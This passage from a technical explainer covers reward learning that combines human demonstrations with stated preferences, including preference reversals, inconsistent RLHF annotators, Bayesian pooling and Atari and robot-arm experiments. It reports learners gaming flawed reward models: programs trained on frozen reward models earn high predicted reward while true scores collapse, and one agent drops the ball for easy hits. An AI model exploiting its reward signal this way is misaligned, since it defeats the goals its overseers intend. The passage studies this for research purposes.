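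Seeing two options together doesn't always give a better answer, though. Hsee and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged possible settlements of a dispute with a neighbour. When they saw both options, 75% found $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbour more acceptable than $500 each. When they rated the settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal split higher. Sunstein (2018) points out in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* that such findings don't establish whether either way of judging is reliable. A passenger takes one ride at a time, so a difference that stands out when two clips are compared may not matter to them during a ride.

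### Risks people read about and risks they live with

People also respond differently to risks they have experienced than to risks described to them. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) offered a choice between 3 points for certain and an 80% chance of 4 points. Of the people who read these figures, 36% took the gamble. Others had to learn about the options by clicking two buttons as often as they liked and seeing what came up, before making one choice that counted. In this group, 88% took the gamble.

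Part of the reason is that people rarely sampled enough to judge the odds accurately. They typically clicked about 15 times, or seven or eight times per button. In seven tries, someone would see the gamble fail at most once about 58% of the time, although it fails one time in five on average.

A driver who has followed other cars closely for years without an accident may demonstrate short gaps because they believe the risk is negligible. The same driver might choose a longer gap in a comparison that stated the probability of a crash. Comparing clips without that figure would not have this effect.

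### Ratings, rankings and missing opinions

Developers of language models face the same problem in the judgments they collect. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected ratings of single answers and direct comparisons of pairs, and found that the preferences implied by the two disagreed 60% of the time. Annotators tended to give denser answers higher ratings but to favour accuracy when they compared answers. In evaluation, a model trained on comparisons came out ahead of one trained on ratings when the evaluators made comparisons, but not when they gave ratings.

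Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, ask whether some annotators have a preference at all. In one dataset, people had sometimes rated the same reply to the same prompt more than once. The researchers examined 44 cases in which a person's ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They attributed 25 of these to the lack of any real opinion, including one in which an annotator rated a chatbot's ordinary reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In 14 other cases, they thought the annotator had formed an opinion on the spot. One annotator rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later.

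These cases can't show how common the problem is, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent and classified them using their own judgment. A second dataset, in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, gives a better idea. Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent. A person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair were within 15 points about 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart about 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a similar request worded differently.

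If people without opinions answer at random, a learner can allow for this with a lower β. A bias in one direction is more serious, and Ghafouri and colleagues found signs of one. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average, and removing the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Some of this may be an artefact, because someone who gives almost every prompt the maximum score has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing these annotators would improve the reward model.

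### How a learner can misread a comparison

A learner can also create a conflict by misinterpreting answers that are perfectly consistent. The usual formula for comparisons assumes that people add up the reward they see within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024), in *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions*, argue that people judge the decisions in the clip instead. On this account, they prefer the clip with less regret:

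regret = the sum, over every decision in the clip, of (value of the best available option − value of the chosen option)

An option's value includes everything that can still happen after the clip ends, assuming the machine makes the best possible decisions from then on.

Suppose a car is behind a slow lorry and has one chance to overtake. The driver loses 1 point for the discomfort of pulling out and gains 3 points for the time saved by getting past the lorry. The clips end as soon as the car has either pulled out or stayed behind the lorry.

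| Decision | Reward during the clip | Reward after the clip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull out | −1 | +3 | +2 |
| Stay behind | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With β = 1, a viewer who added up the reward in each clip would prefer the car to stay behind 73% of the time. A viewer who judged by regret would prefer it to pull out 88% of the time, because staying behind misses an opportunity worth 2 points.

A learner that assumes viewers add up the reward will infer from the 88% that changing lanes is worth +2 in itself, when it is really worth −1. On an empty road, where changing lanes gains them nothing, the same person does it only 27% of the time, so their demonstrations give the correct value. The two estimates conflict systematically even though the person applies a single reward function consistently. A car trained on the misread comparisons would keep changing lanes on an empty road.

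To test the idea, Knox and colleagues taught people the scoring rules of a simulated delivery game and then asked them to compare clips of it. Regret predicted the answers better than summed reward did, and learning with the regret formula led to better behaviour in the game. Regret would also help explain why annotators in Christiano and colleagues' Atari experiments favoured any progress towards passing other cars in a racing game.

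Viewers may not expect a machine to act perfectly after the clip ends, however. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces this assumption with whatever the viewer believes the machine will do. In the lorry example, suppose a botched attempt to overtake scores −17 instead of +3, and the viewer expects the car to botch one attempt in five. The expected reward after pulling out is then 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 17 = −1, which brings the total to −2. As a result, 88% of the time the viewer now prefers the car to stay behind. When driving, the same person trusts their own skill and overtakes 88% of the time. These percentages match those in the lane-change example, but here a single reward function explains both.

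To test whether such beliefs affect comparisons, Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 people online. Some watched a simulated car drive well, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and some saw no video. Participants then compared 15 pairs of clips, each showing a faster and a more cautious version of the same legal manoeuvre. Those who had seen the crash favoured caution more than those who had seen the good driving (p = .015). The difference was small, and neither group differed significantly from those who had seen no video. The researchers also excluded nearly half of the participants, mostly for failing attention checks, and analysed only answers given with extreme confidence. The result is plausible but needs repeating.

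Judges with accurate beliefs about a program don't always produce better training data. In Dandekar and colleagues' simulations, a program that acted at random half the time scored higher on average when the simulated judges knew this (−7.36) than when they assumed it was flawless (−8.45). But a program that acted at random 10% of the time scored higher when the judges wrongly assumed it was flawless (3.11, against 1.47).

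### Is there a preference before the question?

Psychologists disagree about why the form of a question matters so much. Some think people construct preferences when asked for them, using whatever considerations the question brings to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues believe this happens in many areas, particularly with questions about values. Others think people have stable preferences, which each type of question measures with its own distortion. For example, in Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum's (1992) theory, people use the same underlying values to rate and price gambles, but combine them by a different rule for each task.

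If preferences are stable, a designer can try to model how each type of question distorts people's answers and recover one reward function, as the regret formula does in the lorry example. If people construct their preferences when asked, there may be no single function to recover. A more accurate model would then predict how people answer each type of question, but the designer still wouldn't know which answer to act on.

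The CD player results fit the stable view. Students seem to have cared about sound quality all along and needed only to know the usual range to act on it. The results for students who quickly corrected their prices for gambles also fit, although those students may partly have been giving in to the experimenter. The road-safety results are harder to explain this way, because people already had the relevant facts, and it's difficult to think of anything a researcher could tell them that would show how much they really wanted to spend per life. The ratings of "Hello" fit neither view well, since the annotator probably had no preference to distort and hardly anything to construct one from.

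A defender of the stable view could argue that more flexible versions of the Bradley-Terry formula, with separate parameters for each annotator and question, would account for most of these effects. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models are useful, and that it can be reasonable to treat someone's preference for answer A in 75% of contexts as a weak preference and train on it. But they object that a general allowance for noise doesn't distinguish an opinion that shifts with context from the absence of an opinion, and a learner should use only the first.

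Both views may be right, but about different questions. Ghafouri and colleagues expect people to have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better than another, and to construct them while answering when the question is unfamiliar or contested. Developers could check by asking the same people a small share of their questions in two forms. Where the answers differ, they could supply the missing information, as Hsee did, and ask again. If the difference remains, collecting more answers in either form will not remove it, and someone will have to decide which form should count.

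## What does a combined learner conclude when the two signals disagree?

A combined learner usually treats demonstrations and comparisons as evidence about the same reward function and pools them with Bayes' rule. The weight each type of evidence gets then follows from the calculation, and designers rarely choose it explicitly.

### The multiplication rule

The learner starts with a prior, which gives the probability of each possible reward function before any data arrive. Bayes' rule updates it:

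P(reward given all the data) ∝ P(reward) × P(demonstrations and comparisons given reward)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The learner rescales the results at the end so that they add up to 1, a step called normalisation. The last factor is the joint probability of everything the person did and said, which is hard to calculate, so the learner splits it in two:

P(demonstrations given reward) × P(comparisons given reward)

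The Boltzmann rule gives the likelihood of the demonstrations, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives the likelihood of the stated preferences. Jeon and colleagues generalize this by multiplying together one likelihood for each thing the person does, and they allow a different rationality parameter β for each. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) fits six types of feedback, including ratings and corrections, into the same framework.

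Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) built a robot learner on this rule in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*. The robot uses a few demonstrations to update the prior into an initial belief about the person's weights. It then asks the person for comparisons and multiplies the belief by another factor after each answer.

The rule is correct under three assumptions:

- The same reward function lies behind the person's actions and their answers.
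- The human model correctly describes how that reward produces both.
- Given the reward, the errors are independent. A slip on one lane change doesn't make a slip on the next one, or a misjudged clip, any more likely.

If only the independence assumption fails, the main problem is that the learner underestimates its uncertainty. Suppose the driver in the lane-change example answers every comparison by remembering how they drove. The 100 answers then add no information to the 100 drives, but the learner treats them all as 200 independent records, so its standard error falls from 0.15 to 0.11.

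If either of the other assumptions fails, the estimate itself can be wrong. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong human model may infer a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand. Bıyık and colleagues were aware of this danger, since they cite Basu's finding that people want a car to drive more timidly than they do. Their formula still uses the same weights to explain both types of feedback.

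### A hundred drives and a hundred answers

The driver chose the fast option in 88 of 100 lane changes (d = +1) and in 12 of 100 comparisons (d = −1). Let p be the probability of choosing the fast option at a given d. With β = 1 and a prior that favours no value of d, the multiplication rule gives

P(all the data given d) = p⁸⁸ × (1 − p)¹² × p¹² × (1 − p)⁸⁸ = p¹⁰⁰ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁰

This is largest at p = ½, where d = 0. The standard error is 1 ÷ √(200 × 4 × p × (1 − p)), or about 0.07, so the learner assigns 95% probability to d lying between −0.14 and +0.14. That range implies that the driver hardly cares which way the car changes lanes, although the driver had a strong tendency in both sets of data.

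The probabilities of the recorded choices show how this happens:

| Value of d | Probability of the drives | Probability of the answers | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻⁸² | 10⁻⁹⁸ |
| 0 | 10⁻³⁰ | 10⁻³⁰ | 10⁻⁶⁰ |
| −1 | 10⁻⁸² | 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻⁹⁸ |

All these numbers are tiny because any exact sequence of 100 choices is improbable, so only their ratios matter. Indifference fits both sets of data badly, but each of the other values fits one set so much worse that the combined data are 10³⁸ times more probable under indifference.

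Krasheninnikov and colleagues argue that when two sources conflict, every reward function makes at least one of them very improbable, so the product of their probabilities is low everywhere and normalising it probably gives a meaningless result. If the driver's answers had matched their driving, the best value of d would have given the data a probability of about 10⁻³² instead of 10⁻⁶⁰. A designer could test for that shortfall as a sign that something is wrong, but normalisation removes it.

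The result also depends on how much of each type the designer collected. With 180 demonstrations and 20 comparisons from the same driver, about 161 of the 200 records are fast, and the learner finds d ≈ +0.7. With 20 demonstrations and 180 comparisons, it finds d ≈ −0.7. The driver wants the same thing in each case, so a project's budget can settle whether the car hurries. (Giving the two types unequal values of β shifts the balance in a similar way.)

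### Why the distance between the estimates disappears

Krasheninnikov and colleagues include a simpler case, in which each source gives an estimate with Gaussian (bell-shaped) uncertainty. Suppose the estimates are a and b, both with variance σ², which is the square of the standard error. Multiplying two bell curves means adding their exponents, and apart from a minus sign the sum is

(x − a)² ÷ 2σ² + (x − b)² ÷ 2σ² = (x − m)² ÷ σ² + (a − b)² ÷ 4σ²

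where m is the midpoint between a and b. The first term on the right describes a bell curve centred on m with variance σ²/2. The distance between the estimates appears only in the second term. That term doesn't contain x, so it lowers the whole curve by the same factor and normalisation removes it. Two estimates that are 0.1 apart and two that are 2 apart therefore produce equally confident beliefs.

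For the lane changes, this formula gives d = 0 with a standard error of 0.11. The exact calculation gave an even smaller standard error, 0.07, because each record provides more information about d when d is near 0, where the driver's choices are most sensitive to it.

The same arithmetic books Alice a flight that neither source recommends. Krasheninnikov and colleagues set each variance to 1 in their experiments. With that setting, the weights from her words (−1 per dollar and −9 per hour) and from her bookings (the reverse) pool to −5 and −5, each with a standard error of about 0.7. These are the scores for the four flights in their example:

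| Flight | Weights from her words | Weights from her bookings | Pooled weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | −82 | −18 | −50 |
| $2, 5 hours | −47 | −23 | −35 |
| $6, 2 hours | −24 | −56 | −40 |
| $9, 1 hour | −18 | −82 | −50 |

The assistant would pick the five-hour flight and be about 92% sure that Alice prefers it to the two-hour one. It may well be right, because she might exaggerate her hurry when she talks and her thrift when she pays, in which case her true weights lie somewhere in between. Krasheninnikov and colleagues want a learner to take such compromises seriously, but also to keep considering the other flights and check with Alice before it books. With the pooled belief, the assistant has little reason to check.

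Some systems combine the two reward functions without using probabilities. Krasheninnikov and colleagues note that earlier projects commonly multiplied one function by a constant the designer picked, then added the other. With a constant of 1, the lane-change estimates again add up to d = 0, but without any estimate of uncertainty.

### Why more data does not help

If the driver made 10,000 lane changes and 10,000 comparisons, half of the records would still be fast. The learner would still estimate d = 0, and the standard error of that estimate would shrink to 0.007.

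This follows from a general result about wrong models, derived in Stanford's lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016). A learner that looks for the most probable explanation picks the parameters that give the data the highest average log-probability per record. As records accumulate, the law of large numbers brings that average to its expected value under the process that produced the data. The estimate therefore converges on the parameters whose predictions have the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from that process, which is the average of log(real probability ÷ predicted probability) over the real data. The divergence is zero if the model can match the process exactly.

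If a share s of the records are demonstrations, the real process produces a fast choice in 0.12 + 0.76s of them. The learner converges on the d that predicts this share:

d = ½ × ln[(0.12 + 0.76s) ÷ (0.88 − 0.76s)]

This is a good estimate of how likely a record is to be fast if you pick it without knowing whether it is a drive or an answer, but no term in the formula represents what the driver wants.

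The standard reference for this result is White (1982), *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*. White notes that the estimate has a well-defined limit, which may or may not be correct for the quantities the researcher cares about. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, had already studied a learner that keeps a probability distribution over parameter values rather than a single estimate. Under certain conditions, the distribution ends up confined to a set of values that depends on the model, the prior and the real data. The set can contain several values, and Berk gives an example in which the distribution keeps shifting among them indefinitely.

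The lane-change learner does settle, because the log-probability of its data is concave in d and so has a single peak. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (2026) covers models with this concavity. Many older theorems assume that every record comes from the same process, but drives and answers come from different ones. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) offers a preliminary extension to independent records from different processes.

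The standard statistical correction for the confidence of a wrong model does not help here. Bochkina (2022), in *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models*, explains that the uncertainty calculated from such a model is generally wrong, and reviews methods that aim for the sandwich variance, which measures how much the estimate would actually vary from one data set to the next. If the driver repeated both sets of 100, the pooled estimates would scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.05, which is even smaller than the 0.07 the learner started with. The correction measures the spread around the value the estimates converge to, but that value may be far from what the driver wants.

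### Averaging beliefs instead of multiplying them

A learner could instead form one belief from the demonstrations and another from the comparisons, and average them:

P(d) = ½ × P(d given demonstrations) + ½ × P(d given comparisons)

For the lane changes, the averaged belief has one peak at +1 and another at −1, each with a standard error of 0.15, and less than 0.1% of its probability lies between −0.5 and +0.5. Collecting 180 records of one type and 20 of the other would change the widths of the peaks, but each peak would still hold half the probability.

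*Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares averaging probability distributions to a logical "or" and multiplying them to a logical "and". *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues, 2022) explains when each method makes sense. Averaging is appropriate when one source's model is right but the learner doesn't know which, and each source's weight is the probability that its model is the right one. Multiplying is correct when the sources provide independent observations of the same quantity, as long as the learner counts their shared prior only once.

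Alice's case looks more like the first situation, since at least one of the programs that studied her is confidently wrong. Averaging also limits the damage, because the true value of d keeps at least half the probability density that the better source gave it, whereas multiplying can nearly rule that value out. But both sources may be wrong. If the driver hurries at the wheel, is overcautious when watching, and really wants something in between, the averaged belief gives the true value almost no probability.

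Averaging also wastes evidence when the sources don't conflict. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates this with a monster hiding under one of three beds, where two forecasters each nearly rule out a different one of the first two. Averaging their forecasts gives the third bed a probability of only 49.98%. A softened form of multiplying, which takes the square root of the product before normalising, gives it a much more sensible 94.6%, because it gives more weight to each forecaster's near-certainty about where the monster isn't. Softening helps little in the driver example, though, because it still produces a single peak at d = 0, with a standard error of 0.10.

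Engineers who combine readings from several sensors have another reason to avoid averaging probability distributions. *Distributed Estimation using Bayesian Consensus Filtering* (2014) objects that the average typically has several peaks, so it doesn't give a jointly preferred estimate. That is a drawback when the sensors are tracking one object. But when a person's actions and answers disagree, it may be too early for the learner to settle on a single estimate.

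The choice between the two methods makes little difference to the car's next move. A car that maximises expected reward uses only the average value of d, which is 0 under both beliefs, so it is indifferent between the two manoeuvres. Any minor third consideration, such as a small fuel saving, would decide how it changes lanes.

The difference between the multiplied and averaged beliefs matters when the learner can ask questions. Bıyık and colleagues' robot stops asking when even the best available question would provide too little information to justify the burden on the person. By its measure, one more comparison of the two lane changes would provide about 0.004 bits to a learner with the multiplied belief and about 0.47 bits to one with the averaged belief. The first learner would probably stop, while the second would have good reason to continue.

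However, the result depends on what the second learner asks. If it treats the new answer as ordinary evidence, each cautious choice multiplies the odds in favour of d = −1 by about 7.4, so three in a row raise them from even to about 400 to 1. Three more fast drives would bring them back to even. The learner's conclusion will therefore depend on which type of feedback arrives next, unless the new evidence is free of whatever caused the conflict.

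## What has gone wrong when learners combined the two?

The lane-change learner is hypothetical, but researchers have built learners that combine demonstrations with stated preferences and have reported how they failed. The fullest record comes from Atari games, where the score can be used to check independently whether a program has learned the goal. Ibarz and colleagues trained a program on nine of these games with the score blacked out, so it had to learn from demonstrations and comparisons instead.

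### Nine Atari games

An expert game tester had recorded between three and nine episodes of each game, and the program began by imitating them. It then learned from comparisons, using Christiano and colleagues' method. Throughout the 50 million steps of training, an annotator compared pairs of 1.7-second clips of the program's play, and a reward model learned from these judgments. The longest version used 6,800 comparisons, or about nine hours of a person's time. In most runs the annotator was another program, which chose the clip that earned more points, but in a few it was a human contractor.

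The demonstrations kept influencing the program after the imitation stage. In every situation the tester had recorded, an extra training term pushed the estimated value of the tester's move above that of every other move by a fixed margin. In some runs, the researchers also paired early clips of the program's play with random clips of the tester's and automatically labelled the tester's clip as better. This added 1,000 labels to the annotator's first 500.

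With the simulated annotator, the combination beat pure imitation in every game except Private Eye. In six of the nine games, it did so with only 1,133 comparisons. Demonstrations were most useful in games where points are hard to find. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, a learner without them made no progress, because an untrained learner rarely does anything that would give the annotator a reason to prefer one clip over another. In Q\*bert, a learner with demonstrations did better after about 1,100 comparisons than a learner without them did after 6,800.

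These are the average scores with 6,800 comparisons from the simulated annotator:

| Game | Tester | Comparisons only | Comparisons, demonstrations and automatic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Hero | 71,023 | not given | 35,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 |
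| Private Eye | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 |

The combined learner beat the tester's average score in Breakout, Enduro and Pong, but a learner trained without the tester's demonstrations did at least as well in all three.

### Demonstrations that held the learner back

Enduro, a car race, is the clearest case. The tester averaged 641 points and never scored more than 803. The learner that used only comparisons reached about 1,600, and the one that also used demonstrations and automatic labels reached about 1,200. The second learner's driving was a compromise between the tester's and what the comparisons alone would have taught, rather like the lane-change learner's estimate of d = 0. Ibarz and colleagues found that extra comparisons raised the Enduro score only when the learner had no demonstrations.

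The extra training term explains much of this. It kept pushing the program to rate the tester's moves above all others, even after the program had found better ones. Phasing out the term raised the Enduro score but lowered the scores in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the program still depended on the tester's example, so the researchers did not phase it out in their final method.

In Breakout, a good player digs a tunnel through the wall of bricks so that the ball bounces around behind it and clears many bricks at once. The tester never did this. The harm here came from the automatic labels, which always marked the tester's clips as better. A clip of the tester missing the ball could be labelled better than a clip of the program hitting it. Breakout scores vary a lot from run to run, depending on whether the program discovers tunnelling, so the gap between 100 and 85 in the table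 is weak evidence by itself. A similar learner trained on the true score averaged 310.

Demonstrations can also fail for a reason unrelated to the tester's play. At one point the researchers blacked out the score slightly differently in the recordings than in the program's own view of the game. This small mismatch reduced the program's score to zero in the games that relied most on demonstrations.

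### Comparisons that misled the learner

In Private Eye, a detective game, the comparisons were the weaker signal. Even a learner with access to the true score struggles to beat imitation there, and adding comparisons to the demonstrations made performance much worse. A likely reason is that most pairs of clips contain no points, so the simulated annotator labels them a tie and the reward model learns very little about what the program should do. The automatic labels supplied the missing information, and with them the learner averaged 52,000, compared with 42,500 for a similar learner trained on the true score.

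The labels that hurt the learner in Breakout kept it from failing in Private Eye, and they also helped in Hero and Montezuma's Revenge. Whether to assume the demonstrator is right depends on how well the demonstrator plays, and the learner had no information about that.

In Seaquest, the player controls a submarine that has to surface for air, and neither type of feedback taught the program to do so. The tester must have surfaced regularly to average over 74,000 points. The program failed partly because the researchers had removed the breaks between games, so running out of air brought only a small penalty, which the program could make up by shooting enemies for longer. The comparisons also failed to convey how much more valuable it is to rescue divers and bring them to the surface. The simulated annotator never makes mistakes, so it chooses a clip worth 100 points over one worth 10 just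 as consistently as it chooses a clip worth 11 points over one worth 10.

Human contractors caused different problems. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game's score does not penalise deaths. The learner became passive, presumably because doing nothing kept the character alive. Labelling mistakes also contributed, since the contractors mislabelled between 5% and 10% of pairs in the experiments and this game is unusually sensitive to such errors.

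In Pong and Breakout, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. The program sometimes learned to drop the ball because the restart gave it an easy hit. Contractors also favoured clips in which the program seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, which trapped it in repetitive behaviour that led nowhere. Knox and colleagues' regret theory could explain both problems. The contractors were told to judge only what they could see in the clip, but they may still have been thinking about how a death or a missed ball would affect later play. The reward model treated their judgments as measures of immediate reward. The habit is not always harmful. In Beamrider, human comparisons worked better than simulated ones, probably because the contractors rewarded useful steps towards a higher score.

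Some errors in the reward models stayed hidden while an annotator was still giving feedback. Ibarz and colleagues stopped updating the final reward models from successful runs and used them to train new programs from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new programs learned to earn a very high predicted reward while their true scores collapsed. During normal training, the annotator would have seen this behaviour in new clips and marked it down.

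The tester and the annotator were never the same person in these experiments, and often the annotator wasn't a person. In Enduro, the tester presumably shared the goal of scoring well but wasn't very good at the game. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors penalised deaths, which the score ignores, but nobody asked the tester whether they would have done the same. The experiments therefore show that a learner can combine two signals badly, but not that one person's signals conflict. However, the learner has no information about who supplied which signal, so the Enduro program would have learned the same compromise if one person had driven like the tester and judged like the annotator.

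### Robot arms

*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which the same 15 people gave both types of feedback. They used a keyboard to teach a robot arm to reach for a target while avoiding a block and staying low. Each person trained it twice, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They preferred the robot that had learned from both types of feedback (p = .02).

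The striking failure was that the robot that had learned from demonstrations alone often did not even try to reach for the target. The learner had put too much weight on avoiding the block, so when the researchers moved the block closer, the penalty for going near it outweighed the reward for reaching the target. Many participants had struggled with the keyboard controls, and all their demonstrations came from a single layout. The combined learner had this problem much less, but it was given only one demonstration, so the experiment can't show whether 15 comparisons would have corrected for five poor demonstrations.

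Palan and colleagues' simulations suggest that extra demonstrations can hinder learning. For a simulated version of the arm, starting with one demonstration made learning from comparisons faster. Starting with three was worse than starting with one, though still better than none. The researchers think that good demonstrations are hard to produce for this task, and that several poor ones make the learner confident in a reward further from the true one. The extra demonstrations misled the learner even though the program that generated them was trying to maximise the same reward that governed the comparisons.

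Neither part of this project could have revealed a systematic conflict in what people wanted. The researchers told participants the robot's task, so everyone had the same stated goal when demonstrating and when comparing. One version of the method includes the person's own demonstration among the options in each comparison, which would show whether they still like it when they are only watching. But the researchers tested that version only in simulation. In a later experiment on comparisons alone, Bıyık and colleagues asked participants to rank the features of the task beforehand to encourage consistency. This produces cleaner data but discourages the kind of inconsistency that a study of conflict would need to record.

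### Simulated people with only one goal

In most recent tests of combined learners, researchers choose a reward function and use software, not people, to generate demonstrations and comparisons from it. This makes large experiments affordable and provides a correct answer to check against. But because the demonstrations and comparisons come from the same reward function, there can be no systematic difference in the goals behind them.

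Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, used a version of the laptop example in a simulated task where a person teaches a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee without passing over a laptop. The simulated person knows the true reward and gives every type of feedback to maximise it. With six pieces of feedback in total, a learner that received demonstrations, corrections and comparisons did better than versions that received only one or two of these types. It also did better than a learner modelled on the one that played Atari. But the simulated person's demonstrations weren't affected by the effort of moving the arm, which could make a real person take the direct path.

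Combining feedback doesn't always help, even under these favourable conditions. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* reports experiments with six types of simulated feedback. Reward functions learned from demonstrations and corrections resembled the true one least, because the demonstrations came from trained programs that did not maximise it perfectly. Averaging the six learned reward functions matched the best single type for one simulated robot, HalfCheetah, but was no better than the average single type for another, Walker2d. In preliminary tests, combinations that left out corrections did better.

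A simulated humanoid trained on demonstrations moved almost as well as the program that had supplied them, even though the learned reward correlated poorly with the true one. Two learned reward functions can therefore look quite different and still lead to good behaviour, so a designer who finds a mismatch between them should check whether it changes what the machine does.

In *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025) tested a learner that assumes good demonstrations are better than anything the machine does, now or later. It clearly outperformed two existing ways of combining demonstrations with comparisons. The demonstrations came from programs trained on the true reward, so the assumption was probably close to correct. It would have been false in Enduro, where the program overtook the tester. The learner also assumes that bad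 demonstrations are worse than anything the machine does. Brown, Ek and Mullins had to relax that assumption in one of their own tasks, a walk along a cliff edge, because the machine's early attempts were as bad as the examples of what not to do.

Their learner did best with good demonstrations alone in two of four tasks, including landing a simulated spacecraft. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, found something similar with a different learner, which also accepts ratings and emergency stops. They scaled its scores so that 0 is random behaviour and 100 is the performance of a program trained on the true reward. On the spacecraft task, 32 demonstrations alone gave a score of 116. Adding 256 pieces of each of the other three types of feedback lowered it to 94. The loss almost disappeared when they fixed the total amount of feedback and tuned the training settings and how much of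 each type to collect. More feedback from a person with one consistent goal can therefore make a learner worse, so a drop in performance after combining signals is not enough to show that the signals conflict.

Baur and colleagues also tested what happens when the learner's model of the human is wrong, which comes closer to a conflict. They corrupted one type of feedback at a time without telling the learner. On two small grid worlds, the learner kept at least 90% of its normal score when comparisons, ratings or stops were corrupted, but only 38% on one grid and 50% on the other when demonstrations were. Each figure comes from only ten runs, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the drop is large. The learner had just one demonstration, alongside 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stops.

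One demonstration can do so much damage because the learner treats every move in it as a separate, very reliable choice. The simulated demonstrator had a β of 0.1, while the learner assumed a β of 10. If one of two moves is worth half a point more than the other, the demonstrator picks it 51% of the time, but the learner expects 99%, so it infers a strong preference from moves that are nearly random.

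This still tests noise, not a different goal, so it doesn't show how the learner would perform with a person who always takes the direct path over the laptop. Baur and colleagues acknowledge that real feedback may contain systematic biases and judgments that change with the context, which they leave for future work.

A conflict could look like success by some measures. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* treats each piece of feedback as a constraint on the reward function and measures the remaining ambiguity by the volume of weights that satisfy every constraint. Suppose the driver in the lane-change example always changes lanes fast and always picks the cautious clip. The driving then requires d to be at least 0, and the answers require it to be at most 0. Only d = 0 satisfies both, and the set of weights with d = 0 has zero volume. By this measure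 the learner has removed all ambiguity about what the driver wants, but it has settled on a value that neither the driving nor the answers support.

Researchers could use their existing simulators to test for systematic conflict. In the coffee task, for instance, they could make the simulated person count the effort of moving the arm when demonstrating but not when comparing, and see which path the robot takes.

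## Does a conflict show that the model of the human is wrong?

A systematic conflict makes it hard for a learner to decide what to do, but it is also evidence about the learner's assumptions. In the lane-change example, suppose the driver has one reward function that determines both the driving and the answers, and the human model correctly describes how the driver gets from that reward to each. Then the learner's two estimates of d should converge as data accumulate, because they are estimates of the same number. They stay 2 apart, so at least one of these two assumptions is false.

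This reasoning applies only to quantities that we can infer from the data. We can infer d from the lane changes, but not the separate weights on time and gap, so a disagreement about those weights would not refute the model of the human.

A false assumption could be any of several. Each of them suggests a change that should narrow the gap if that assumption is to blame:

| What may be wrong | How it causes a conflict | What to change |
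|---|---|---|
| The options the learner assumes | The person can't perform the trajectory they like best | Give them better controls |
| A missing cost | Moving the arm is tiring, but watching it isn't | Make the arm easier to move |
| A missing feature | The driver hears the engine, but the clips are silent | Add sound to the clips |
| The rule for reading answers | Viewers judge what will happen after the clip ends, as in the regret model | Let the clips run longer |
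| The assumption of one reward | The driver wants something different as a passenger | Ask which clip they would rather have driven |

The last row differs from the others because the learner may have interpreted both the driving and the answers correctly and be wrong only in assuming that they share a reward. A combined learner's human model includes that assumption, so a conflict does show that the model as a whole is wrong, but not that the learner has misinterpreted either signal.

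### The pooling test

Economists have a formal test for such conflicts because they often combine records of what people chose (revealed preferences) with survey answers about what they would choose (stated preferences). In *Estimation of switching models from revealed preferences and stated intentions* (1990), Ben-Akiva and Morikawa developed a way to combine the two that allows for both bias and random error in the survey answers. In *Pooling stated and revealed preference data in the presence of RP endogeneity* (2018), Helveston, Feit and Michalek describe the test economists commonly use to decide whether combining the data is justified, and credit it to Swait and Louviere (1993).

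The test first has to allow for differences in noise. Under the Boltzmann rule, choices depend only on β multiplied by the weights, so a person who answers carelessly will seem to have smaller weights on everything. Carelessness shrinks all the weights by the same factor and leaves their ratios unchanged. The test therefore lets each source have its own noise level and asks whether one set of ratios fits both:

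1. Fit the weights to the demonstrations alone and record the log-likelihood, which is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to the recorded choices. Values closer to zero mean a better fit.
2. Do the same for the comparisons.
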